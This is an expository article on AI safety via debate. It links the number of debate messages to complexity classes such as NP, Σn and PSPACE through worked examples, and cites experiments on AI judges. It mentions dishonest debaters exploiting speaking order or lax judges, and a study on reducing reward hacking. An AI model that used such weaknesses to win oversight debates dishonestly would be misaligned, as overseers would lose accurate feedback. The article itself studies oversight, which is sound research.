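# How the number of rounds in an AI safety debate determines which questions it can settle

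## What a debate is and how its length is counted

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite sides, and a judge with less knowledge or skill than either picks the winner. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways people can keep giving accurate feedback to systems more capable than they are.

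Developers commonly train AI systems by rewarding behaviour people rate highly. This works as long as people can recognise a good result, even one they could not produce themselves, such as a robot's backflip. It stops working when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. Another system with a reason to look for flaws can point it out, but that criticism may also be flawed and need a reply, and so on, with each reply making the debate longer. For an idealised debate, complexity theory (the branch of computer science that sorts questions by the time and memory needed to answer them) links the number of replies to the kinds of question the debate can settle.

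### The game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge looks at the question, answers and statements and decides who won, perhaps under the instruction that Irving and colleagues suggest: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each debater towards whatever wins most often. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

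In a training run described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) polled an AI judge eight times on each debate and rewarded each debater with its share of the votes. A debater with six of the eight votes received 0.75 and its opponent received 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change the best way to play.

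Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Bob wins if the debate stops after two statements, Alice probably wins if it stops after three, and Bob is ahead again after four. The judge's feeling of certainty is therefore a poor guide to when to stop. The debate should run until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

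The debaters follow one line of argument rather than listing everything that bears on the question, such as the beaches in Bali or the weather in Alaska in February. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered Bob's Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice. The line is one path through a tree of points and counterpoints too large for anyone to read. The hope is that two strong opponents, each steering towards the other's weakest point, will reach the part of the tree that decides the question. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which Irving and colleagues explicitly claim but leave to experiments to test.

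### The idealised judge

Nobody can prove a theorem about what a human judge will conclude, so Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm, H. It reads the question and the debaters' statements, then returns 1 if Alice wins or 0 if Bob wins. H can be any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Complexity theorists group yes-or-no questions into families. "Is this number prime?" is a family with one question for each number, and the size of each question is the number of digits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times some fixed power of the question's size. The class P contains every family that some polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly.

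The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts two procedures. Euclid's method for checking whether two numbers share a divisor takes at most about five divisions for each decimal digit of the smaller number. Finding a number's factors by trying every smaller number takes work proportional to the number itself, so each extra decimal digit multiplies the work by ten. For a question of n = 100 symbols, an algorithm that needs n³ steps takes a million, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes more than 10³⁰. Theorists treat a problem as feasible for a computer if it can be solved in polynomial time, which is a generous standard because n¹⁰⁰ also counts as polynomial.

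H stands for a judge who can follow an argument of reasonable length and check its steps but cannot search through an exponential number of possibilities. Since H has to read what the debaters write, each statement can also have at most polynomial length. The debaters are assumed to be unlimited so that if a debate fails to settle a question, the cause is the judge or the rules and not the debaters' ability. This is a strong assumption, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) wrote *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* largely to remove it.

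H also carries out its check without error, whereas people bring prior beliefs to a debate and may keep them whatever the debaters say. Irving and colleagues therefore call their complexity results analogies. The results give an upper limit on what this kind of supervision could achieve if everything else went well.

A strategy specifies a player's move in every position they might face, and a winning strategy beats every opponent. Under optimal play, a side that has a winning strategy uses it. Exactly one side has a winning strategy if the game ends after a set number of moves, draws are impossible and neither player has hidden information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* traces this fact to Ernst Zermelo in 1913. So once H and the number of statements are fixed, the question alone determines who wins under optimal play. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. A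 debate settles a family of questions if there is a judge H for which Alice has a winning strategy whenever the true answer is yes, and Bob has one whenever it is no.

### Choices as quantifiers

With no statements at all, the judge answers alone by computing H(q), where q is the question. Now let Alice make one statement, x. She wins under optimal play if she can find an x that makes H accept, which is the same as saying that such an x exists:

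∃x H(q, x) = 1

The symbol ∃ reads "there is". If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice needs an x that holds up whatever he says:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

The symbols ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for all") are called quantifiers. The idea of explaining them by who gets to choose goes back at least to the philosopher C. S. Peirce's 1898 lectures. Each further reply in a debate adds another quantifier, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob. Complexity theorists sort questions into levels by how many times the two quantifiers alternate, and they call these levels the polynomial hierarchy.

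In the vacation debate, suppose the judge can rank any two destinations correctly. H then accepts if Alice's destination x is at least as good as Bob's y, and the formula means that some destination is at least as good as all the others. This is true of any finite list, so the useful result is Alice's winning move. Only a best destination wins against every reply, and the judge finds it by comparing a single pair.

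*Proofs, Games, and Alternation* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000), a lecture for undergraduates, gives an example in which Bob speaks first. The question is whether a given circuit C is as small as possible, meaning that no circuit with fewer gates computes the same function. Bob argues that it isn't, and presents a smaller circuit D that he claims computes the same function. Alice replies with an input x on which the two circuits give different outputs. The judge runs both circuits on x and compares the outputs, which takes little time. C is as small as possible exactly when, for every smaller circuit D, there is an input x on which C and D give different outputs. A judge working alone by brute force would have to test every smaller circuit on up to 2ⁿ inputs, where n is the number of input wires.

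The order of the quantifiers matters because the later speaker has heard the earlier one. Suppose Alice and Bob each name a whole number and the larger number wins. For every number Bob names there is a larger one, so Alice wins if she speaks second. There is no number larger than every number Bob could name, so she loses if she speaks first.

### Messages, alternations, words and rounds

The length of a debate can be measured in at least four units. A message is one uninterrupted statement by one side. An alternation is one or more consecutive messages by one side before the other replies. Words (or bits, in theoretical work) measure how much text the debaters produce. The fourth unit is the round, whose definition varies from paper to paper.

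In the theory, a debate's place on the ladder depends on its number of alternations. If Alice sends ten short messages in a row, the formula begins "there is x₁, there is x₂" and continues up to x₁₀. This is equivalent to "there is a list of ten items". Bob says nothing in between that Alice could react to, so she can choose all ten items before she starts and send them as one message. Ten polynomial-length messages joined together still have polynomial length, and the same is true if the number of messages in the block grows polynomially with the length of the question. The ten messages therefore count as one alternation and add no more levels than a single message would. Barrington and Maciel note that strict turn-taking is unnecessary as long as it is clear who moves next. They count changes of speaker, so their figure is one lower than the number of blocks.

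*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which Alice and Bob disagree about the output of a large circuit. Alice writes down the value of every gate, one bit per move, and then Bob replies by naming one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, Alice makes about a million moves, but the debate has only two alternations. The judge can also read far less than the debaters write. Bob's reply takes about 20 bits and checking the gate he names takes three more, so about 23 bits decide the debate.

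The term "round" causes the most confusion. Irving and colleagues count every message as a round, so Alaska followed by Bali is a "two round debate". In most experiments, a round is an exchange in which both sides speak. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses three rounds by default and tests a sequential version in which Bob sees Alice's latest argument before he writes his own. Three of these sequential rounds contain six alternating messages, or six rounds by Irving and colleagues' count. Matching "three rounds" directly to the theory would therefore place this format three levels too low.

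*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. With two arguments per round, each debate had six messages and at most 900 words. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) kept the three rounds but lowered the limit to 100 words per argument, or at most 600 per debate. In both studies the debaters wrote simultaneously within each round, so the six messages were not six alternating turns.

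The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues is closer to the older usage. Its formats have one message (a solution), two (a solution and a critique) or three (a solution, a critique and a rebuttal), and the "additional debate round" in its abstract is the rebuttal alone.

| Format | Messages (rounds by the 2018 count) | Exchanges by both sides | Alternations | Limit on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
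| Vacation debate, opening answers only | 2 | 1 | 2 | none stated |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, with rebuttal | 3 | one and a half | 3 | 50 to 150 words for each critique or rebuttal |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, sequential | 6 | 3 | 6 | not compared here |
| Khan and colleagues | 6 | 3 | simultaneous speech | 900 words in all |
| Carro and colleagues | 6 | 3 | simultaneous speech | 600 words in all |

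Theoretical papers also count rounds differently. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, both debaters send a message in every round, and neither sees the other's until the round is over. For the debaters to take turns, one of them must send an empty message in each round, so six alternating messages take six rounds. In the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a round is also a pair of messages, but Bob writes his after seeing Alice's, so six alternating messages take only three rounds.

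## One message, two messages, and any fixed number

### The judge alone, and one advocate

A debate with zero messages is just the judge's computation H(q), and it settles the questions in P. For example, if a program reads an n-bit input and always stops within a number of steps polynomial in n, the judge can find out whether it crashes on a particular input by running it.

Now ask whether the program crashes on any input at all. With n = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ inputs, so the judge can't try them all. Alice can, because the theory puts no limit on her computing power. If she finds a crashing input x, she sends it to the judge, who runs the program once. Questions of this form make up the class NP:

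∃x H(q, x) = 1

Finding x may be extremely hard. The definition only requires that x has at most polynomial length and that H can check it in polynomial time.

Suppose instead that the program never crashes and Alice wants to prove it. A record of every test run would have 2ⁿ lines, far too many to send. Some safe programs have short safety proofs, such as those with no instruction that could fail. But nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every safe program, and most theorists believe there is none. Barrington and Maciel make the same point about colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. A valid colouring proves that it can be done, but no kind of proof is known to be short for every network where it can't.

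The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. "Is this program safe on every input?" is one of them:

∀y H(q, y) = 1

Here H accepts if the program runs on y without crashing. Only Bob speaks in this debate. He wins by naming an input y that crashes the program, which he can do exactly when the program is unsafe.

Some questions are in both NP and coNP. One is whether a whole number N has a prime factor smaller than k. If it does, Alice names one. If it doesn't, she lists all the prime factors of N, and the judge checks that they multiply to N and that each is prime and at least k. For example, 8051 = 83 × 97. If k is 90, Alice proves that the answer is yes by naming 83. If k is 80, she proves that it is no by listing both factors.

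### Two messages

Is there a smaller circuit that computes the same function as a given circuit C? Alice opens with a circuit D. Bob replies with an input y on which he says the two circuits differ. The judge counts the gates and runs both circuits on y:

∃D ∀y [D has fewer gates than C, and D(y) = C(y)]

This is the opposite of the earlier question about whether C is as small as possible, so Alice now speaks first instead of Bob.

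Suppose C computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c), which takes three gates. Alice proposes a AND (b OR c), which takes two. The circuits agree on all eight inputs Bob could choose, so Alice wins. If she had proposed a AND b, a single gate, Bob could have replied with a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, where C outputs 1 and Alice's circuit outputs 0.

From Alice's message alone, the judge couldn't tell whether D agrees with C on all 2ⁿ inputs. The claim that they agree is a coNP claim, like the claim that a program never crashes, and in general Alice has no short proof of it. Bob's reply makes a proof unnecessary because he will name a difference if one exists. If he doesn't name one, the judge can conclude that D and C agree on every input.

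However, the circuit debate gives the judge a different kind of evidence from a crashing input. A crashing input settles the matter regardless of who found it or why. After the circuit debate, the judge has only seen two circuits agree on one input, which is little evidence unless Bob was able and willing to find a difference. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, distinguishes these two situations. A judge may have good reason to trust the outcome of optimal play without being able to verify the answer.

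The questions that two messages can settle in this way, with Alice speaking first, form the class Σ2. Choosing a vacation has the same structure. Suppose the options are itineraries with ten stops, each chosen from a hundred places. There are 10²⁰ possible itineraries, but the judge only has to compare Alice's with Bob's. Bob needs to find an itinerary that is better than Alice's, but it doesn't have to be the best one.

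Irving and colleagues compare this with amplification, a related method in which a person splits a question into subquestions and gives them to copies of the AI system. To find the best of many options by comparing pairs, amplification needs something like a knockout tournament, whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of options. The tournament has ten levels for 1,024 destinations and about 67 for the 10²⁰ itineraries, while the debate takes two messages in both cases. Debate has this advantage because an opponent picks the comparison, and Irving and colleagues note that amplification gains it too if an adversary chooses the subquestions.

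When a hidden problem such as a late passport could change the judge's ranking, two messages may not be enough.

### Three messages

Machine-learning theorists use the VC-dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, to measure how flexible a collection of rules is. Each rule accepts some points and rejects the others. A collection shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points "accept" or "reject", some rule in the collection produces that labelling. The VC-dimension is the size of the largest set the collection shatters.

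Whether the VC-dimension is at least k is a question with three alternating choices. Alice names k points, Bob names a labelling of them, and Alice names a rule that fits:

∃ k points ∀ labelling ∃ rule [the rule gives every point its label]

Suppose the points are the whole numbers from 1 to 9 and each rule accepts the numbers in one interval. For k = 2, Alice names the points 2 and 5. Bob can label them in four ways, and Alice has a reply to each.

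| Bob's labelling | Interval Alice can name |
|---|---|
| Accept 2 and 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Accept 2, reject 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Reject 2, accept 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Reject 2 and 5 | 7 to 9 |

The VC-dimension is therefore at least two. For k = 3, Alice names three numbers, and Bob can ask her to accept the smallest and largest but reject the middle one. No interval does that, so Bob wins and the VC-dimension is exactly two.

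Each debate uses only one row of the table, and Bob picks it. Alice could try to save a message by sending a rule for every labelling along with her points, but she would need four rules for two points and more than a trillion for 40. If she waits for Bob to choose a labelling, she needs to send only the rule for that one.

A collection that can shatter 40 points has at least 2⁴⁰ rules, so we can't list them one by one in the question. We can instead describe them with a circuit that takes a rule's number and a point, and outputs 1 if the rule accepts the point. Schaefer (1999) proved in *Deciding the Vapnik-Cervonenkis Dimension is Σ₃ᵖ-Complete* that this version of the question is among the hardest that three messages can settle.

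The question becomes much easier if the rules are listed in a table. Shattering k points takes at least 2ᵏ rules, so a table of 1,000 rules can shatter nine points at most. *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension* (2025) recounts that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed the table version is complete for LogNP, a class inside NP. The number of messages a question needs thus depends partly on how it is written down. The judge's time is measured against the length of the question, so the judge has time to read every rule in a table, but would not if a short circuit described the same collection.

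### The general definition

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give the definition for any fixed number n. A family of questions is in Σn if there is a polynomial-time judge H and a polynomial p such that the answer to q is yes exactly when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … Qxₙ H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) = 1

Each message has p(|q|) bits, where |q| is the length of the question. The last quantifier, Q, is ∃ if n is odd and ∀ if n is even. The definition of Πn is the same except that the quantifiers start with ∀, so Bob speaks first. Σ1 is NP, Π1 is coNP, and both Σ0 and Π0 are P.

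Swapping the answers yes and no turns a question in Σn into a question in Πn, because negation changes each "some" into "every" and each "every" into "some". For example, "it is not the case that some x beats every y" means the same as "for every x there is some y that x does not beat". "Is there a smaller circuit?" is in Σ2, so its opposite, "Is this circuit as small as possible?", is in Π2.

*Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Schaefer and Umans, 2002), a catalogue of problems from the second level upwards, lists a problem in Π2 about arguments. The input is a list of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. A set of arguments is defensible if no member attacks another and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks a member. The problem is to decide whether a given argument belongs to every defensible set that can't be enlarged and remain defensible. Bob names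 a defensible set that leaves the argument out, and Alice tries to name a larger defensible set that contains all of Bob's. The answer is yes exactly when Alice can do this for every set Bob could name.

A debate can always include an extra message that H ignores, either at the start or at the end. Every question in Σn or Πn is therefore also in both Σn+1 and Πn+1. Theorists conjecture that each level contains questions the previous one doesn't, but they haven't proved it. The polynomial hierarchy is the union of all these levels. Each level has a fixed number of messages, however long the question is. If the number can grow with the question's length, the class is PSPACE.

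### Replacing Bob with an oracle

An equivalent definition replaces the second debater with an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that correctly answers any question from a chosen family in one step. Σ2 contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time judge can check with an oracle for NP. In the circuit debate, Alice sends D and the judge asks the oracle, instead of Bob, whether any input separates D from C. Similarly, Σn+1 is NP with an oracle for Σn.

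A two-message debate can do everything an oracle can, even if the judge would ask the oracle a hundred questions and choose each one only after hearing the previous answer. Bun (2023) proves this in *PH via oracles, alternation*. Suppose each question asks whether some program has a crashing input. Alice writes out the whole consultation in advance, with all hundred programs and answers. She includes a crashing input for each program she labels "crashes", and Bob can reply with a crashing input for a program she wrongly labels "safe".

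The judge then checks that each program in Alice's record is the one they would have asked about next, given the answers before it. If Alice gave a wrong answer, either her crashing input fails the check or Bob can expose the mistake. This saves work in the same way as the earlier debate about a million-gate circuit, where Bob only had to find one mistake.

### The hardest questions at each level

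A family of questions is complete for a level if it belongs to that level and every other family in the level can be translated into it. The translation must run in polynomial time and turn each question into one question with the same answer. A debate format that settles a complete family can therefore settle every family in the level.

For Σn, the standard complete family consists of formulas with n blocks of true-or-false variables. Alice sets the variables in the first block, Bob sets those in the second, and so on. Alice wins if the formula comes out true. Schaefer and Umans credit the completeness result to Stockmeyer and Wrathall. Here is a formula in which Alice sets a and b and Bob sets c:

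(a OR c) AND (b OR NOT c) AND (NOT a OR NOT b)

If Alice speaks first, she loses. If she sets a to false, Bob sets c to false and the first bracket fails. If she sets b to false, Bob sets c to true and the second bracket fails. If she sets both to true, the third bracket fails whatever Bob chooses. If she speaks after Bob, she wins by giving b the same value as c and a the opposite value.

These formulas can represent any debate of the same length because a formula can describe the judge's computation step by step. In Barrington and Maciel's version of the proof, extra variables record the intermediate results. When Alice speaks last, those variables can go in her final block, so they don't add another alternation. When Bob speaks last, the same construction describes a computation that ends in rejection, and the extra variables go in his block.

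The catalogue by Schaefer and Umans, last updated in 2008, contains more than 80 problems. Most are at the second level, and it lists only eight entries under the third. Mathematicians seem to have found far fewer natural questions that need a third message. This doesn't show that longer debates are rarely useful, since the standard formulas provide complete questions for every level.

It can take decades to find out exactly how hard even a simple question is. One example is the formula version of the circuit question, which is whether a given formula has an equivalent in which variables occur at most k times. Alice writes down a shorter formula and Bob looks for an assignment of true and false on which the two differ, so the question is clearly in Σ2. Whether it was also complete for Σ2 had been open since at least 1979. In 2008 Buchfuhrer and Umans proved completeness under a looser kind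 of translation, which can combine the answers to several minimisation questions. Jaakkola (2026), in *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions*, proved it under the strict kind, with a proof that OpenAI's model GPT-Sol-6.1 discovered.

The proof translates another complete question for Σ2: given a list of conditions that together cover every case, do some k of them already cover every case? Alice names k conditions and Bob names a case they miss. The translation produces a formula in which two variables count so heavily towards the total length that a short equivalent can use each of them only once. The rest of the length limit leaves room to mention k of the conditions in the part of the formula that matters. Buchfuhrer and Umans had to ask further minimisation questions to work out their length limit, but the new proof gives it directly. As a result,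 one debate about one formula now settles any question in Σ2. Jaakkola's interest in the problem came from explainable AI. If a formula describes how a classifier behaves, its shortest equivalent is a compact explanation that is correct on every input.

### Levels and training methods

Irving and colleagues pair each number of messages with a way of training AI systems. In their table, "steps" and "rounds" both mean single messages.

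| Steps | Formula | Complexity class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P = Σ0 | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP = Σ1 | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ2 | Two-round games |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, …) | Σn | n-round games |
| Polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | PSPACE | Variable-round games |

In supervised learning, the model learns to reproduce answers that people provide. It may average out their random mistakes, but it can't go beyond the judgement that produced the answers. In reinforcement learning, the person only has to recognise a good solution, and in the two-round game an opponent helps by pointing out flaws.

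Hubinger extends the comparison to other training proposals and places imitation learning, where a model copies human answers, at the lowest level, P. He counts a proposal as reaching a class if a polynomial-time human has some strategy under which a perfectly trained model answers every question in that class correctly. Real training may fall well short of this.

One commenter on the post objected that P is a poor description of what people can do. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses even though the general problem is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together even though that is in P. The objection is right about individual questions, because complexity classes describe how the work grows as questions get longer, not how long a question a particular person can handle.

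### When the first speaker chooses the answer

In all the examples so far, Alice argues for yes. With the sides fixed like this, one message settles the crash question whichever answer is true. If a crashing input exists, Alice names it. If none exists, she can't, so Bob wins without speaking and the judge concludes that the program is safe.

The situation changes if the first speaker may answer yes or no and has to defend that answer. A system trained to answer questions is in this position, because nobody tells it beforehand which answer is correct. It should be able to win by defending the correct answer, whether that is yes or no.

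Suppose the debate has n alternations and the same debater goes first, whichever answer she gives. For the true answer to win and the false one to lose, "yes" must be equivalent to a formula with n quantifiers that starts with ∃, which means the question is in Σn. "No" must also be equivalent to such a formula, which means the question is in Πn. So a debate of fixed length handles both answers only for questions in both Σn and Πn. It works for those questions because the judge can use one check for "yes" and another for "no".

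A one-message debate can settle a question only if the question is in both NP and coNP. The question about prime factors qualifies because each answer has a short proof. The crash question qualifies only if every program that never crashes has a short proof that it never crashes. If the judge requires such a proof, an honest debater may have none to send. If the judge accepts "it never crashes" without proof, a dishonest debater can make that claim about a program that does crash.

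The same thing happens with two messages. A debater who says a smaller circuit exists can present it, and Bob can then object. If she says none exists, Bob has to propose one, and the debate ends before she can name an input on which it fails. The vacation debate avoids this problem. Suppose the question is whether any best itinerary is visa-free. The debater names a best itinerary whichever answer she gives, choosing a visa-free one if there is one. Bob then needs a better itinerary to refute a yes, or a visa-free one that is at least as good to refute a no, so two messages are enough for both answers.

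One extra message removes the difficulty in every case. If the first speaker's answer is no, she says only that, and Bob then starts the original debate for yes. For example, if she says a program never crashes, Bob replies by naming an input that he claims crashes it, so the debate takes two messages instead of one. In general, n + 1 messages are enough to debate either answer to any question in Σn or Πn. If the number of messages may grow polynomially with the size of the question, one more is always allowed, so the restriction disappears. Similarly, an algorithm for a problem in PSPACE can reverse its final answer without using any more memory.

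In practice, speaking order can give one side an advantage, even when the format allows the truth to win. Irving and colleagues measured this in a game where two debaters take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge who sees nothing else. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels in total, the honest debater won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second and had the last word. The gap was larger when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, with the honest debater winning 67.4% of games when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved second.

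Irving and colleagues suggest several ways to correct for an unfair speaking order. The debaters could speak simultaneously, or they could hold a second debate with the order reversed, though a second debate doubles the judge's work. If the judge gives scores instead of just picking a winner, the disadvantaged side could receive a fixed bonus, like the 6.5 points the second player gets in Go.

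## When the number of messages grows with the question

A format with ten alternations allows only ten, however long the question is. This matters for questions about games such as Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on an N×N board and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. One such question is whether the player to move can force a win from a position early in the game. Alice and Bob can settle this by playing the game out, and the judge only has to find the winning chain of stones at the end. Stones stay where they are placed, so a game has at most 121 moves on an 11×11 board and 10,000 on a 100×100 board. Any fixed limit on the number of moves would cut the game short on a large enough board.

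The alternative is to choose a rule that gives each question its own limit. It takes about N² symbols to write down a position on an N×N board, so one message per symbol leaves room for the whole game. In general, the rule is a polynomial p, and a question of length |q| gets m = p(|q|) messages:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … Qxₘ H(q, x₁, …, xₘ) = 1

Everyone still knows the number of messages before the debate starts. Since each message also has polynomial length, the judge has time to read the whole debate.

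If the limit is too short, a debater can argue that it is. Irving and colleagues give the example of a 100-message debate about a game that may last more than 100 moves. Alice says the game will take too long to resolve, then plays to delay the result while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob wins within that limit, he has shown she was wrong.

### Polynomial memory

The class PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An algorithm can erase memory and use it again, so a little memory goes a long way. A counter with 100 binary digits can pass through more than 10³⁰ values. Irving and colleagues list several kinds of question in PSPACE:

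- what state a simulation reaches after exponentially many steps, if its state has polynomial size
- the result of a search through an exponentially large tree of polynomial depth
- who wins a game with polynomially many moves under perfect play
- how many objects an exponentially large collection contains, if each object is easy to check

"AI safety via debate" proves in Theorem 1 that every family of questions in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge H with which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many messages gives the right answers. The converse is also true, so these debates settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

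The mathematics is decades older than AI safety debate. Fortnow recounts in *Beyond NP* (2005) that Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer combined the quantified formulas with any number of blocks of variables into a single family and proved it complete for PSPACE. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer then developed a general theory of machines that alternate between "there is" and "for all" choices. They showed that such a machine can answer the same questions in polynomial time as an ordinary machine can with polynomial memory. Fortnow explains their result as a game in which two players take turns writing bits and a polynomial-time judge picks the winner, which is the idealised debate that Irving and colleagues proposed for AI systems 13 years later.

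Theorem 1 follows from the result about formulas. The judge translates the question into a quantified formula, and Alice and Bob debate it by setting its variables. The translation takes polynomial time, so the formula has at most polynomially many variables. Even if the debaters set one variable per message, the debate has polynomial length.

### Why debate reaches no further than PSPACE

To prove the converse, we need an algorithm that uses polynomial memory to work out who wins a debate under optimal play. Suppose a debate has 100 messages of 100 bits each, and Bob speaks last. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible debates, but the algorithm only has to store one at a time.

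The algorithm starts with a debate in which every message is all zeros, and runs H to see who wins. It then tries every other value for Bob's last message, counting upwards in binary. If any value wins for Bob, he wins from that position, and otherwise Alice does. The algorithm records the winner as a single bit and moves on to the next value of Alice's message just before it. It continues like this back to the first message.

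For each of the 100 messages, the algorithm stores the value it is trying and one bit for whether the speaker has found a winning message yet. This takes 10,100 bits, plus some working memory for H, which the algorithm reuses for every debate. H can't use more memory than it has time to write to, so the total is polynomial. The running time is enormous, but PSPACE has no time limit. This algorithm is a depth-first search of the game tree, and Barrington and Maciel use it to prove the general result.

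### The halving game

An example shows more directly how a debate can stand in for a very long computation. Suppose a program runs for 1,024 steps and Alice claims to know its final state. A state includes everything in the program's memory and its current place in the code, so each state determines the next.

Alice names the state halfway through, after step 512. She is now claiming that the program gets from the start to this midpoint in 512 steps, and from there to her final state in another 512. If her final state is wrong, at least one of these two claims is false. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice names the midpoint of that half, and they continue until, after ten exchanges, only one of the 1,024 steps is in dispute.

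Suppose Alice's states are correct up to step 699 and wrong from step 700 onwards.

| Exchange | Alice names the state after step | Her state is | Stretch Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | correct | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | wrong | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | correct | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | wrong | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | correct | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | correct | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | correct | 696 to 704 |
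| 8 | 700 | wrong | 696 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | correct | 698 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | correct | 699 to 700 |

Bob disputes the first half if the midpoint is wrong and the second half if it is correct. The disputed stretch therefore always starts in a correct state and ends in a wrong one. At the end, the judge runs one step of the program from the state after step 699 and gets a different state from the one Alice named for step 700. Making up new states as she goes along doesn't help Alice, because Bob's rule works whatever she names. If she tells the truth throughout, every stretch Bob can choose is correct and she wins.

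The judge could run a program of only 1,024 steps. Alice could also write out every state and let Bob point to the first mistake, which takes two alternations, as in the debate about a million-gate circuit. When n is large, the judge can't run a program of 2ⁿ steps and Alice can't write out the whole record. But each exchange still halves the disputed stretch, so n exchanges are enough, and a hundred can settle a dispute about more than 10³⁰ steps.

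This covers everything in PSPACE. If a program's state always fits in s bits, the program has at most 2ˢ possible states. It would loop forever if it returned to an earlier state, so if it stops, it does so within 2ˢ steps. The debate therefore needs s exchanges, and Alice writes s bits in each one, for a total of s² bits. For a program with a 1,000-bit state, she writes a million bits and Bob writes a thousand. The same squaring appears in a theorem by Chandra and colleagues, where a computation that uses S units of memory becomes an alternating one that takes about S² steps.

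The idea of naming a midpoint comes from a theorem by Walter Savitch, and Barrington and Maciel call their version the Savitch game. Obiedkov (2025), in *Complexity Theory*, calls the method "middle-first search". Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) use it to sketch why debate reaches PSPACE.

It also explains how Stockmeyer and Meyer could translate such long computations into short formulas. Suppose we want a formula for "u leads to v in 1,024 steps". We could write that there is a midpoint w such that u leads to w in 512 steps and w leads to v in 512 steps. But each of those claims has to be split in the same way, so after ten halvings the formula contains 1,024 claims about single steps. If we write instead that there is a midpoint w such that, for each half, the claim about that half is true, we write out only one shorter claim. For 2ⁿ steps, the formula then has n pairs of quantifiers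 instead of 2ⁿ copies of the one-step claim.

The halving game doesn't work if the steps are random. Suppose each step is a coin flip and Alice claims that all 1,024 flips came up heads. Whichever flip Bob singles out, heads is a plausible result, so the judge has no reason to reject it. The game can establish that an outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. Irving and colleagues note that including the random numbers in the question makes the simulation deterministic again, but they doubt that practical AI systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulation is chaotic. Bob could sometimes expose a misleading run by pointing to an implausible statistic, such as the number of heads, but they don't expect a suitable statistic to exist in general. In 2018 they left open how to debate random simulations in a natural way.

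### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. Bob picks a half he says she miscounted, and Alice splits it the same way, until only one number is left. The judge checks that Alice's counts add up and tests whether that last number is prime.

For example, there are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She says that four are below 8, which is true, and that three are from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the count for 12 to 15. She claims one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15, and Bob disputes the count for 14 to 15. Alice then has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime. She chooses 15, and the judge finds that it is divisible by 3.

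This debate takes four exchanges, and a debate over the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100. The fastest direct method that Irving and colleagues cite needs around 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵, to count them.

Debates about averages work similarly. To debate the mean of a million records, Alice and Bob can keep splitting the data set in half until one record is left, which takes 20 exchanges. The idealised judge could read all the records and calculate the mean, but a person may not have time. Irving and colleagues add that the debaters would need to describe each subset in a way the person understands.

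### Between a fixed limit and a polynomial one

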